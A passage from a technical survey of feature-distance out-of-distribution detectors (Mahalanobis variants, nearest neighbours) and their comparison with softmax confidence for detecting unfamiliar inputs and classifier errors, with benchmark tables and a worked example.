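The two findings are compatible. Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in style, which may well affect features that are irrelevant to telling cats from trucks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images share a style but differ in content, so we expect the difference to appear in the directions that separate classes.

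### Subtracting a background distance

To remove the uninformative directions, Ren and colleagues fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the training features without regard to class. If D₀ is an input's squared distance under this background model, the relative Mahalanobis score is

min over c of (D_c − D₀).

In a direction where the classes do not differ, the class model and the background model have nearly the same mean and variance, so their contributions cancel. Apart from constants, the score compares how likely the input is under the class that fits it best with how likely it is under the data as a whole.

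The table gives the AUROC on several of their tasks:

| Task and network | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Genetic sequences, trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Requests to a virtual assistant, pretrained BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
| The same requests, BERT after fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
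| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, vision transformer after fine-tuning | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

The correction helped a lot on features from pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned, but made little difference after fine-tuning, except on the genetic sequences. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not separate the classes, so there is less to subtract.

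The relative score was also more stable during training. On the genetic sequences, the plain score's AUROC reached 0.66 early in training, then fell to 0.53, close to chance, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy.

### Scaling features to unit length

By 2025, researchers knew that the Mahalanobis detector worked very well with some ImageNet classifiers and badly with others that were just as accurate. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of images that people had checked for stray ImageNet objects. The false-positive rate, here and below, is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. It was 58.2% for SwinV2-B, the more accurate classifier, and 31.3% for a ViT-B/16.

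Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors from one class have about the same length. SwinV2-B's feature vectors varied far more in length, both within and between classes, and the distributions had heavy tails. The spread of individual classes also differed substantially from the shared covariance. The ViT-B/16, trained with a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularization called augreg, fit the Gaussian assumptions much better.

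In SwinV2-B, the score largely tracked the length of the feature vector. Images with short vectors got small distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector accepted many unfamiliar images. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors had been accepting even images of a single flat colour, which often activate a network only weakly and so produce short vectors.

The remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else, then compute the means, the covariance and the distances as usual. On NINCO, this cut SwinV2-B's false-positive rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of unfamiliar images, with these average false-positive rates:

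| Detector | Original features | Unit-length features |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| k-NN | – | 48.9% |
| fDBD (the boundary-based detector described earlier) | 47.8% | – |
| MSP | 52.7% | – |

Scaling improved the plain score on 41 of the 44 classifiers, and on 30 of them Mahalanobis++ was the best method tested. One classifier, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, accounts for more than a point of the average gain because its rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the improvement doesn't depend on that case. Scaling also fixed the flat-colour problem. The plain score failed on 5 to 14 of 17 sets of simple artificial images, depending on which of three classifiers was used, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

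Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, whose vector lengths were already well behaved. Length can evidently carry some useful information, and discarding it then makes detection worse. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, therefore make the scaling adjustable by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 gives it unit length. They choose β from the geometry of the familiar data alone, and report that this typically works better than a fixed β.

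*MahaVar* (2026) also builds on Mahalanobis++. A familiar image tends to be much closer to the nearest class mean than to the others, so the spread of its distances to the class means contains information that the smallest distance leaves out.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian model altogether. Their detector works as follows:

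1. Divide the feature vector of every training image by its length, and store the results.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Compute the straight-line distance from the new vector to every stored one, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest, r_k.
4. Flag the input if r_k is above a threshold, usually set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar examples. The distance between two unit-length vectors depends only on the angle between them, so the detector compares directions in feature space. Scaling vectors to unit length matters even more for this detector than for the Mahalanobis score; without it, the average false-positive rate on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. Familiar images tended to have longer vectors in this network, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

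With k fixed, a larger r_k means a lower estimated density of training data. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r_k is optimal under this density estimate if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar data are scarce. Real unfamiliar inputs may cluster near the training data.

**Choosing k.** With k = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training image can make an unfamiliar input look normal. With a very large k, the ball may extend well beyond the input's cluster. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. That is about 1% of the images in one class for CIFAR-10, 40% for CIFAR-100 and most of them for ImageNet, so class size gives no simple rule. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet images, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10. A ball that held 1,000 of the original points holds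 about 10 of the remaining ones, so r_k stays roughly the same.

**Memory and speed.** A k-NN detector that stores 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images needs about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The means and shared covariance of a Mahalanobis detector take about 25 megabytes. But the k-NN search is fast. On a ResNet-50, classifying an image and computing its MSP took 7.0 milliseconds. Adding the k-NN search raised this to 10.3, and searching only 1% of the training images brought it back to 7.0 with no loss of accuracy. The Mahalanobis baseline in the same comparison took 35.8 milliseconds. Adding a class is easy with either method, since k-NN needs the new vectors and Mahalanobis needs one more mean and an updated covariance.

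Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class for normality, and the test rejected the Gaussian model. A method that assumes no particular shape, such as nearest-neighbour detection, can follow clusters that are curved, lopsided or split in two. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes a choice between compact summaries of the training data and local comparison with stored examples, and proposes boxes around the data as another option.

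However, a false assumption does not necessarily make a detector worse. On CIFAR-10, k-NN had a lower average false-positive rate than Mahalanobis (29.2% against 37.9%) because Mahalanobis did very badly on two sets of scene photographs. Mahalanobis was better on the other three unfamiliar sets, and much better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%). On ImageNet, k-NN was clearly better, with 54.7% against 87.4%.

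In these comparisons, k-NN had an advantage over Lee and colleagues' method because its features were scaled to unit length. When Müller and Hein scaled the features for both, Mahalanobis++ beat k-NN on all 44 ImageNet classifiers. Even unscaled Mahalanobis did better than k-NN on average. But scaling can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues also tested networks trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, and there k-NN won by 38.5% to 63.2% against a Mahalanobis method that does normalize its features. *COMBOOD* (2026) also found that nearest-neighbour distance was more accurate than Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer and needed less computation. Which method wins seems to depend more on the network and the test images than on whether the features are Gaussian.

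### A worked example

A small example, which leaves out the scaling to unit length, shows how the two distances can disagree. Class A has five training points, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). Class B has the same shape, centred on (4, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4, and the second has a variance of (0.04 + 0.04)/5 = 0.016. The two features are uncorrelated, so the shared covariance matrix has these variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

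A new point p = (2, 0) is halfway between the class means, on the decision boundary, and inside the convex hull of the ten training points. A second new point, q = (0, 1), is directly above the centre of class A, far from the boundary and outside the hull.

The Mahalanobis distance from p to either mean is 2/√0.4, or about 3.2. The distance from q to the mean of class A is 1/√0.016, or about 7.9. The Mahalanobis detector therefore gives q a much higher anomaly score than p.

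With k = 3, the nearest-neighbour detector gives p a higher anomaly score than q. The closest training points to p are (1, 0) and (3, 0), both at distance 1, followed by the two class centres at distance 2, so p's third-neighbour distance is 2. The three closest points to q are at distances 0.8, 1 and 1.2, so q's third-neighbour distance is 1.2.

| | p = (2, 0) | q = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.2 | 7.9 |
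| Third-neighbour distance | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Third-neighbour distance in units of spread | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| MSP under the Gaussian model | 0.50 | almost 1 |

The reversal comes from the units, not from using neighbours instead of averages. If we divide each feature by its standard deviation before looking for neighbours, the third-neighbour distances become 3.2 and 8.1, and k-NN agrees with Mahalanobis. *Beyond the Class Subspace* points out more generally that directions with high variance dominate straight-line distances, whether or not they are informative. It makes the same criticism of Mahalanobis distance, but the criticism applies less well there because dividing by the variance counteracts this effect.

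The relative Mahalanobis score agrees with k-NN, but for a different reason. The background Gaussian has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 4.4 and 0.016. For p, the squared distances are 10 to a class and 0 to the background, which gives a score of 10. For q, they are 62.5 and 63.4, which gives −0.9. The second feature has the same variance in both classes and does not separate them, so its contributions to the two distances cancel. As a result, q gets the same score as the centre of class A, the most typical point in that class.

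Which ranking is right depends on what the second feature measures. If it measures something like brightness, q may be an ordinary member of class A in unusual light. But if it responds to a kind of object that never appeared in training, q may be the most important input to reject.

### Which detectors win, and where

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They trained on four sets of small images and sorted the unfamiliar sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model of images and text. They then ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC and looked for groups of top-ranked scores that were statistically indistinguishable.

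| Test images | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (finding the classifier's own errors) | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No single family |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

Energy combines all the logits into one number. CTM measures the angle between a feature vector and a class mean, and NNGuide weights the classifier's confidence by similarity to the nearest training examples. The Residual, ViM and kernel PCA scores measure how much of a feature vector falls outside the subspace or surface that the training data occupy. The pNML score measures how easily the final layer could be refitted to give the input any label at all.

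On the convolutional network, scores based on the logits did best when the unfamiliar images resembled the training set, and scores based on feature geometry did best when the images were more distant. The transformer did not show this pattern. Sorting the unfamiliar sets only into near and far, as most benchmarks do, would have hidden some of these differences, because the methods that did best on the mid group would have tied with many others.

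Mahalanobis++ beat the original Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it was rarely among the best scores on these small images. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the original was best in 6%. This fits Müller and Hein's results and suggests that scale accounts for part of the disagreement between benchmarks. The comparison did not include plain k-NN or the relative Mahalanobis score.

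Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried discarding the low-variance directions before computing each score. This improved the original Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, so the low-variance directions that helped Kamoi and Kobayashi detect house numbers are often noise.

They attribute the variation in which detector works best to how close each network is to neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class shrink to a single point and the final weights line up with the class means. VGG-13 was close to collapse, while the transformer was not. To test this, they trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks alone to recommend detectors based on eight measurements of collapse, then applied it to ResNet-18s. They scored each recommended shortlist by the gap in AUGRC between its best detector and the best detector overall. Compared with always using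 CTM, the shortlists cut this gap by 55% on near images, 75% on mid images and 80% on far images.

However, each shortlist contained about eight of the 22 detectors, and its score assumes that the user can pick the best one. Random shortlists of the same length achieved more than half of the improvement in every group. On 47 ImageNet classifiers and on the fine-tuned transformers, they did about as well as the recommended shortlists.

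## Does a distant representation mean an unfamiliar input?

Distance detectors are based on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual feature vectors. Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that we have little reason to expect this from an ordinary classifier. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its own classes. A network that tells cars from trucks may rely on features that dogs share with trucks, and training doesn't reward it for learning what sets dogs apart from vehicles. Distance measures how unusual the features are, and confidence measures how clearly one class beats the others, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

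### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to classify with 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Confidence can fail in the same way. A smaller network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

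A training set with only three classes is an extreme case. Cats were the only animals in it, so any feature that separates animals from vehicles was enough to identify them. But narrow training sets are common in medicine and industry, and *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for them. If every training image is a tissue slide, knowing that an image is a tissue slide does not help to predict its label. A network that keeps only what it needs to predict the label will therefore discard that information. The proof assumes perfect compression, which real networks only approach.

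They tested classifiers on collections such as satellite images, leaf diseases and tissue slides, leaving out a third of the classes each time. They also tested DINOv2, a vision model that other researchers had pretrained on very varied images without labels. These are the average AUROCs on ten of the collections:

| Detector | Unseen classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
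| MSP, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 0.783 | 0.874 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 0.784 | 0.944 |
| k-NN, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| k-NN, DINOv2 without fine-tuning | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2 filter, then k-NN on the ResNet-50 | 0.758 | 0.992 |

DINOv2 almost always detected foreign images but was poor at detecting a new class of tissue or leaf. The last row combines the two networks. A filter rejects any image that is farther from its neighbours in DINOv2's features than 99% of training images are from theirs, and the classifier's own features are used to score the rest. The combination worked less well on an eleventh collection, of rocks, because a few odd training images, including one of a marble countertop, raised the threshold.

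Another option is to change the training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes training a classifier to reproduce, alongside its usual task, the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classifier's classes. On eight single-domain collections, this lowered the average false-positive rate for images from other domains by 11.6 percentage points with Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 with k-NN. By contrast, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training penalty that pulls each class into a tighter cluster made OOD detection worse.

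### Is the information missing, or just hard to find?

A low AUROC could mean that the features don't differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, or that they do differ but the distance gives the difference too little weight. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled feature vectors from both kinds of image. They used four ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar sets: textures, wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from outside the thousand ImageNet classes. On the harder sets, even the oracle made mistakes on new images. The researchers treat its error, 1 minus its AUROC, as the minimum for any detector that uses the same features.

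Strictly, this bounds only linear scores. Suppose there is one feature, with two equally common familiar classes at −1 and 1 and unfamiliar inputs at 0. No linear score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than chance, but distance to the nearest class mean separates them perfectly.

In practice, a linear classifier seems to find most of the information that separates familiar from unfamiliar features. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell the two apart. The linear classifier's average AUROC was 0.989 on 11 ImageNet networks and 0.945 on CIFAR-100 networks, compared with 0.991 and 0.942 for the small neural network. These figures also suggest that complete overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features is the smaller problem for large classifiers.

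Irrelevant features are the larger problem. Li and colleagues computed principal components from familiar and unfamiliar images together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best, and measured Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, and on the vision transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Nobody could do this in deployment, because it requires having the unfamiliar images in advance. Components chosen for one set of unfamiliar images also may not suit another. On one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made textures and wildlife harder to detect. The relative Mahalanobis score, which uses only familiar data, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

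Lee and Kang measured how much performance is lost when the unfamiliar data change. They fitted a linear classifier with some unfamiliar datasets and tested it on one they had left out. They compared it with VarRatio, a score that needs no unfamiliar data and combines the smallest Mahalanobis distance with the variance of the distances to all the classes.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
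| VarRatio, no unfamiliar data | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Linear fit, tested on new images from the same unfamiliar dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear fit, tested on an unfamiliar dataset left out of the fit | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted classifier did worse than the score that had used no unfamiliar data. The classifier had mostly learned to recognize particular datasets, so the oracle's AUROC overstates how much information the features contain about novelty in general.

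A formula explains the loss. Let Δ be the displacement of an unfamiliar dataset's mean from the familiar mean, in units of the data's spread, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other unfamiliar datasets. A linear score fitted to the dataset itself achieves a separation of ‖Δ‖, while one fitted to the others achieves ‖Δ‖ cos θ, so the loss is

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

For example, if ‖Δ‖ is 3 and cos θ is 0.4, the separation falls from 3 to 1.2, and with bell-shaped scores the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.80. On the ImageNet networks, the average cosine was about 0.42 for scores that could respond to individual classes, so different kinds of unfamiliar data lie in quite different directions. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

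*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in a different signal, the change in a transformer's output when some of its attention heads are switched off. Across 19 tests, a linear classifier with access to labels identified the unfamiliar class with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. In the hardest case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.88, while the detectors without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.60.

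Balachandran also traced one failure to a mistake in the test. A detector had scored 0.326, far below chance, at flagging memos as unfamiliar among other office documents. But the training set included memos, so they should have counted as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911 and plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937. Mahalanobis distance also scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on three other document types, each left out of training in turn. So a new class that resembles the familiar ones is not always as hard to detect as the dogs were.

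### Familiar inputs that look abnormal

The opposite error is to flag a familiar input as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse on a desk. A good classifier should divide its probability among those classes, which lowers its confidence. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. Scores based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, even though the multi-object images came from the same distribution as the training set.

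Distance is less reliable for rare classes. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) trained networks on versions of CIFAR in which some classes had many images and others very few. In several networks, the rarest classes had feature vectors 13% to 49% longer than those of the most common classes. As in Müller and Hein's networks, these differences in length distort the distance. A rare class also has too few images for a reliable estimate of its own covariance matrix.

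In one network trained on the ten-class version, Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class had an AUROC of 0.465, so unfamiliar images tended to score as slightly more normal than familiar ones. Sharing one covariance among the classes did not help (0.454). Scaling features to unit length raised the AUROC to 0.777, and doing both raised it to 0.857, so the original features contained useful information that the distance had obscured. These are averages over all classes, so they don't show how many of the remaining false alarms came from rare classes.

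Flagging an input from a familiar class can still be useful if the network misclassifies it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes an oddly written 5 that landed in a sparse region, and the network classified it as a 0.

### What the proposed remedies repair

**Hybrid scores** combine features and logits in the hope that the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested ViM, an established hybrid, and a simple sum of Mahalanobis distance and MSP. Both helped many networks detect textures, but neither was consistently better on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD. Adding logits also cannot separate a dog from a cat when both have the same feature vector.

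**Outlier exposure** adds unfamiliar images to training and teaches the network to give every class equal probability on them. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that had been altered or came from a different source, presumably because the training made the network less confident on a wide range of images that it could otherwise have classified. Outlier exposure may therefore make a classifier worse at handling blur or a new camera.

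Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much plausible versions of a model disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian final layer to fixed ResNet-18 features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the Bayesian model's OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model.

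This argument is weaker for ensembles of whole networks. Enough familiar data can determine a linear layer's outputs everywhere, but a flexible network's outputs only where the data lie. Yousefzadeh's small networks, for example, agreed on their training points and differed outside the hull. Such disagreement could persist however much familiar data the networks were trained on, but it would not help detect unfamiliar inputs if all the networks had learned to ignore the same features.

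Larger models and more data help more than the other remedies, but slowly. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, MSP accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images on a ResNet-18 and 56% on the largest DINOv2 model. Using the largest logit instead lowered the DINOv2 figure to 45%. Even the oracle had an error of more than 5% on that model. Some networks improved sharply after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but that dataset includes the ImageNet-OOD classes, so they were no longer new to those networks.

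Larger models had not solved this problem by September 2026. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a test set of unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's own validation set. The best result came from DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters and 90.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Its best detector still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 80.2% for a ResNet-50. The test may be harsher than it looks, because the training set probably contains similar images, which the networks would have learned to label as familiar classes.

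**Generative models** estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but a low probability does not make an input more likely to have come from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a model of familiar data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give a one-variable example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but a model that did this would fit the familiar data badly, because its centre would be far to the left of 0.

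Real models showed the same conflict. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's features, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they did so. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting wildlife but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately even though it had never trained on them.

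Others think generative methods are still worth pursuing. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to poor density estimation. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend likelihood ratios as a principled method. A ratio does address the objection from Bayes' rule, but it requires a distribution for the unfamiliar inputs, and the result depends on how well that distribution matches the inputs that arrive.

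### Usefulness without a guarantee

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. For example, someone could defeat a fixed detector by choosing only unfamiliar inputs that it scores as normal. The theorem applies to every detector, so the limit is not specific to classifiers. It does not rule out good performance on the inputs that people meet in practice.

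Distance detectors have usually worked well on inputs very different from the training data. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that these detectors easily detect images from other domains but do worse on new classes from the same domain. Pretrained features help further. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 without fine-tuning performed about as well as a more complex specialized method, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four unfamiliar datasets. A hospital could use such features to catch a chest X-ray sent to a tissue classifier by mistake, even if they missed a new type of tumour.

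*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation that fits this record: detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A chest X-ray lacks nearly all the features that a tissue classifier responds to, but a new tumour may lack very few. Some of the missing information may still be recoverable. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that small weights in the final layer suppress features that could reveal a new class, and it improves detection by using the features both before and after those weights are applied.

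The apparent difficulty of detecting new classes also depends on which ones a test includes. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) ranked thousands of new classes by how confidently each of 525 ImageNet classifiers responded to them. Detection by MSP was much better on the easy classes and fell to near chance on the hardest. This was partly by design, because the hardest classes for each classifier were those on which it had been most confident. One new class was the Viceroy butterfly, which differs from the familiar Monarch mainly by a black line across its hindwing. Every classifier labelled more than half of the Viceroys as Monarchs. An entomologist would count these errors as failures, but many other users would not.

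Someone who knows which unfamiliar inputs matter can test for them, but must tune carefully. Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant on one unfamiliar dataset did not hurt performance on others, but every more flexible fit they tried performed better in validation than on a new kind of input.

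## Do feature distances find mistakes that confidence misses?

A feature distance that detects unfamiliar inputs well may still detect wrong answers poorly, because a classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. The distance is worth adding to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) only if it detects errors that have a high MSP.

### Right answers on strange images

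Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, compared the two tasks on radar images. They trained 50 copies of a small ResNet to recognize ten kinds of target in simulated images, adding heavy random noise so that the networks would also work on real ones. They then flagged every image whose nearest-neighbour distance in feature space exceeded a threshold that about 99% of the noisy simulated images passed. One of the networks gave these results:

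| Test images | Share flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 2% | 83% | 96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 66% | 98% | 99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 30% | 52% | 76% |
| Real, from higher up | 88% | 25% | 36% |

Without the noise, two thirds of the simulated images counted as outliers, yet the network classified nearly all of them correctly. The outlier flag was somewhat informative on real images from similar angles, where it caught 194 of the network's 417 errors but also flagged 212 correct answers.

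Pooling the second and third sets, which are the same size, removes even that benefit. In the pool, the network was right on 84% of both the flagged images and the others. Leaving out the noise moved more images away from the training data than switching to real radar did, but it reduced accuracy far less.

Comparing whole networks gave similar results. Across the 50 copies, the share of images that passed the distance test correlated significantly with accuracy only for real images from similar angles, where the correlation was at most 0.36.

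### Two ways to divide three groups

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains the conflict by dividing inputs into three groups: familiar images that the classifier gets right, familiar images it gets wrong, and unfamiliar images. An OOD detector should separate the unfamiliar images from all the familiar ones. A failure detector should separate the images the classifier gets right from both other groups. A new score can therefore improve OOD detection by making familiar errors look more like right answers, which makes failure detection worse.

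They found a case of this with the logit-based energy score. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used wildlife photographs as the unfamiliar images. Energy was a better OOD detector than MSP, but it was no better at separating the wildlife from correctly classified images, with an AUROC of 0.941 against 0.942. It was much worse at separating misclassified familiar images from correctly classified ones, at 0.821 against 0.904. Its advantage in OOD detection came from ranking the classifier's mistakes as more normal than MSP did.

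Scores that ignore the final layer did worse still on familiar errors. One such score is the length of the residual, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. Its AUROC was 0.913 for detecting images of random noise but 0.476 for familiar errors, about the same as guessing.

### Two benchmarks from 2022

By 2022, researchers had proposed many alternatives to MSP but had mostly tested them in separate fields, each with its own measures. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from these fields on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They tested each classifier on ordinary images and on several kinds of shift: corrupted images, subclasses missing from training, and new classes. None of the published methods consistently beat MSP.

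The table compares MSP with Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Subclasses missing from training | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
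| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance performed best only in some of the tests that included new classes. For those tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's errors on familiar images, so the last three rows show only how well each score separates images of new classes from correctly classified familiar images.

They also found that rounding had made MSP look worse than it is in many comparisons. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish 0.999999999 from 1. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 was so confident that rounding affected 82% of its test images, and the resulting ties lowered MSP's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Using 64 bits restored the ranking. When a new method beats MSP on a very confident network, part of its lead may therefore come from rounding.

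Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, ran a similar comparison on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. They tested nine confidence scores on images from the same source as the training data, using the same network architecture and regularization wherever possible. No score consistently beat softmax confidence. They found the same when they repeated the tests on two other architectures, using only the methods that needed less computation.

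Averaging the outputs of three networks, one of the alternatives, raised accuracy on the CT scans from 90.2% to 92.1%, but across the datasets it did not consistently make the remaining errors easier to find. Better calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time, does not necessarily help either. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that made the same predictions in the same order of confidence. One was almost perfectly calibrated and the other's confidence never fell below 90%, yet both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

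Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's 2025 comparison, described earlier, agrees with these benchmarks about errors on familiar images.

### Trust Score

One of the nine scores in the medical benchmark does use distance, but in a way that takes the prediction into account. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced the Trust Score, which compares how close an input is to its predicted class and to the nearest other class. The method has three steps:

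1. Within each class, discard a chosen fraction of the training examples, starting with those farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour. These may be outliers or mislabelled.
2. For a new input, find the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
3. Divide the second distance by the first. A low result is a warning, and a result below 1 means that the nearest example belongs to a different class from the predicted one.

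In the earlier cat-and-dog sketch, Q and R had the same MSP, although only Q was close to a training example. Without the filtering step, the Trust Score is about 41 for Q, 1.4 for R, and 1.1 for P, which is near the decision boundary. The Trust Score approaches 1 for any point far enough from all the data, so it can flag remote points that MSP accepts.

On five small tabular datasets, the Trust Score found errors better than the classifier's own confidence did, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or a logistic regression. On larger image datasets it gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues describe their CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. The Trust Score's advantage also shrank as they trained a network on handwritten digits and it became more accurate.

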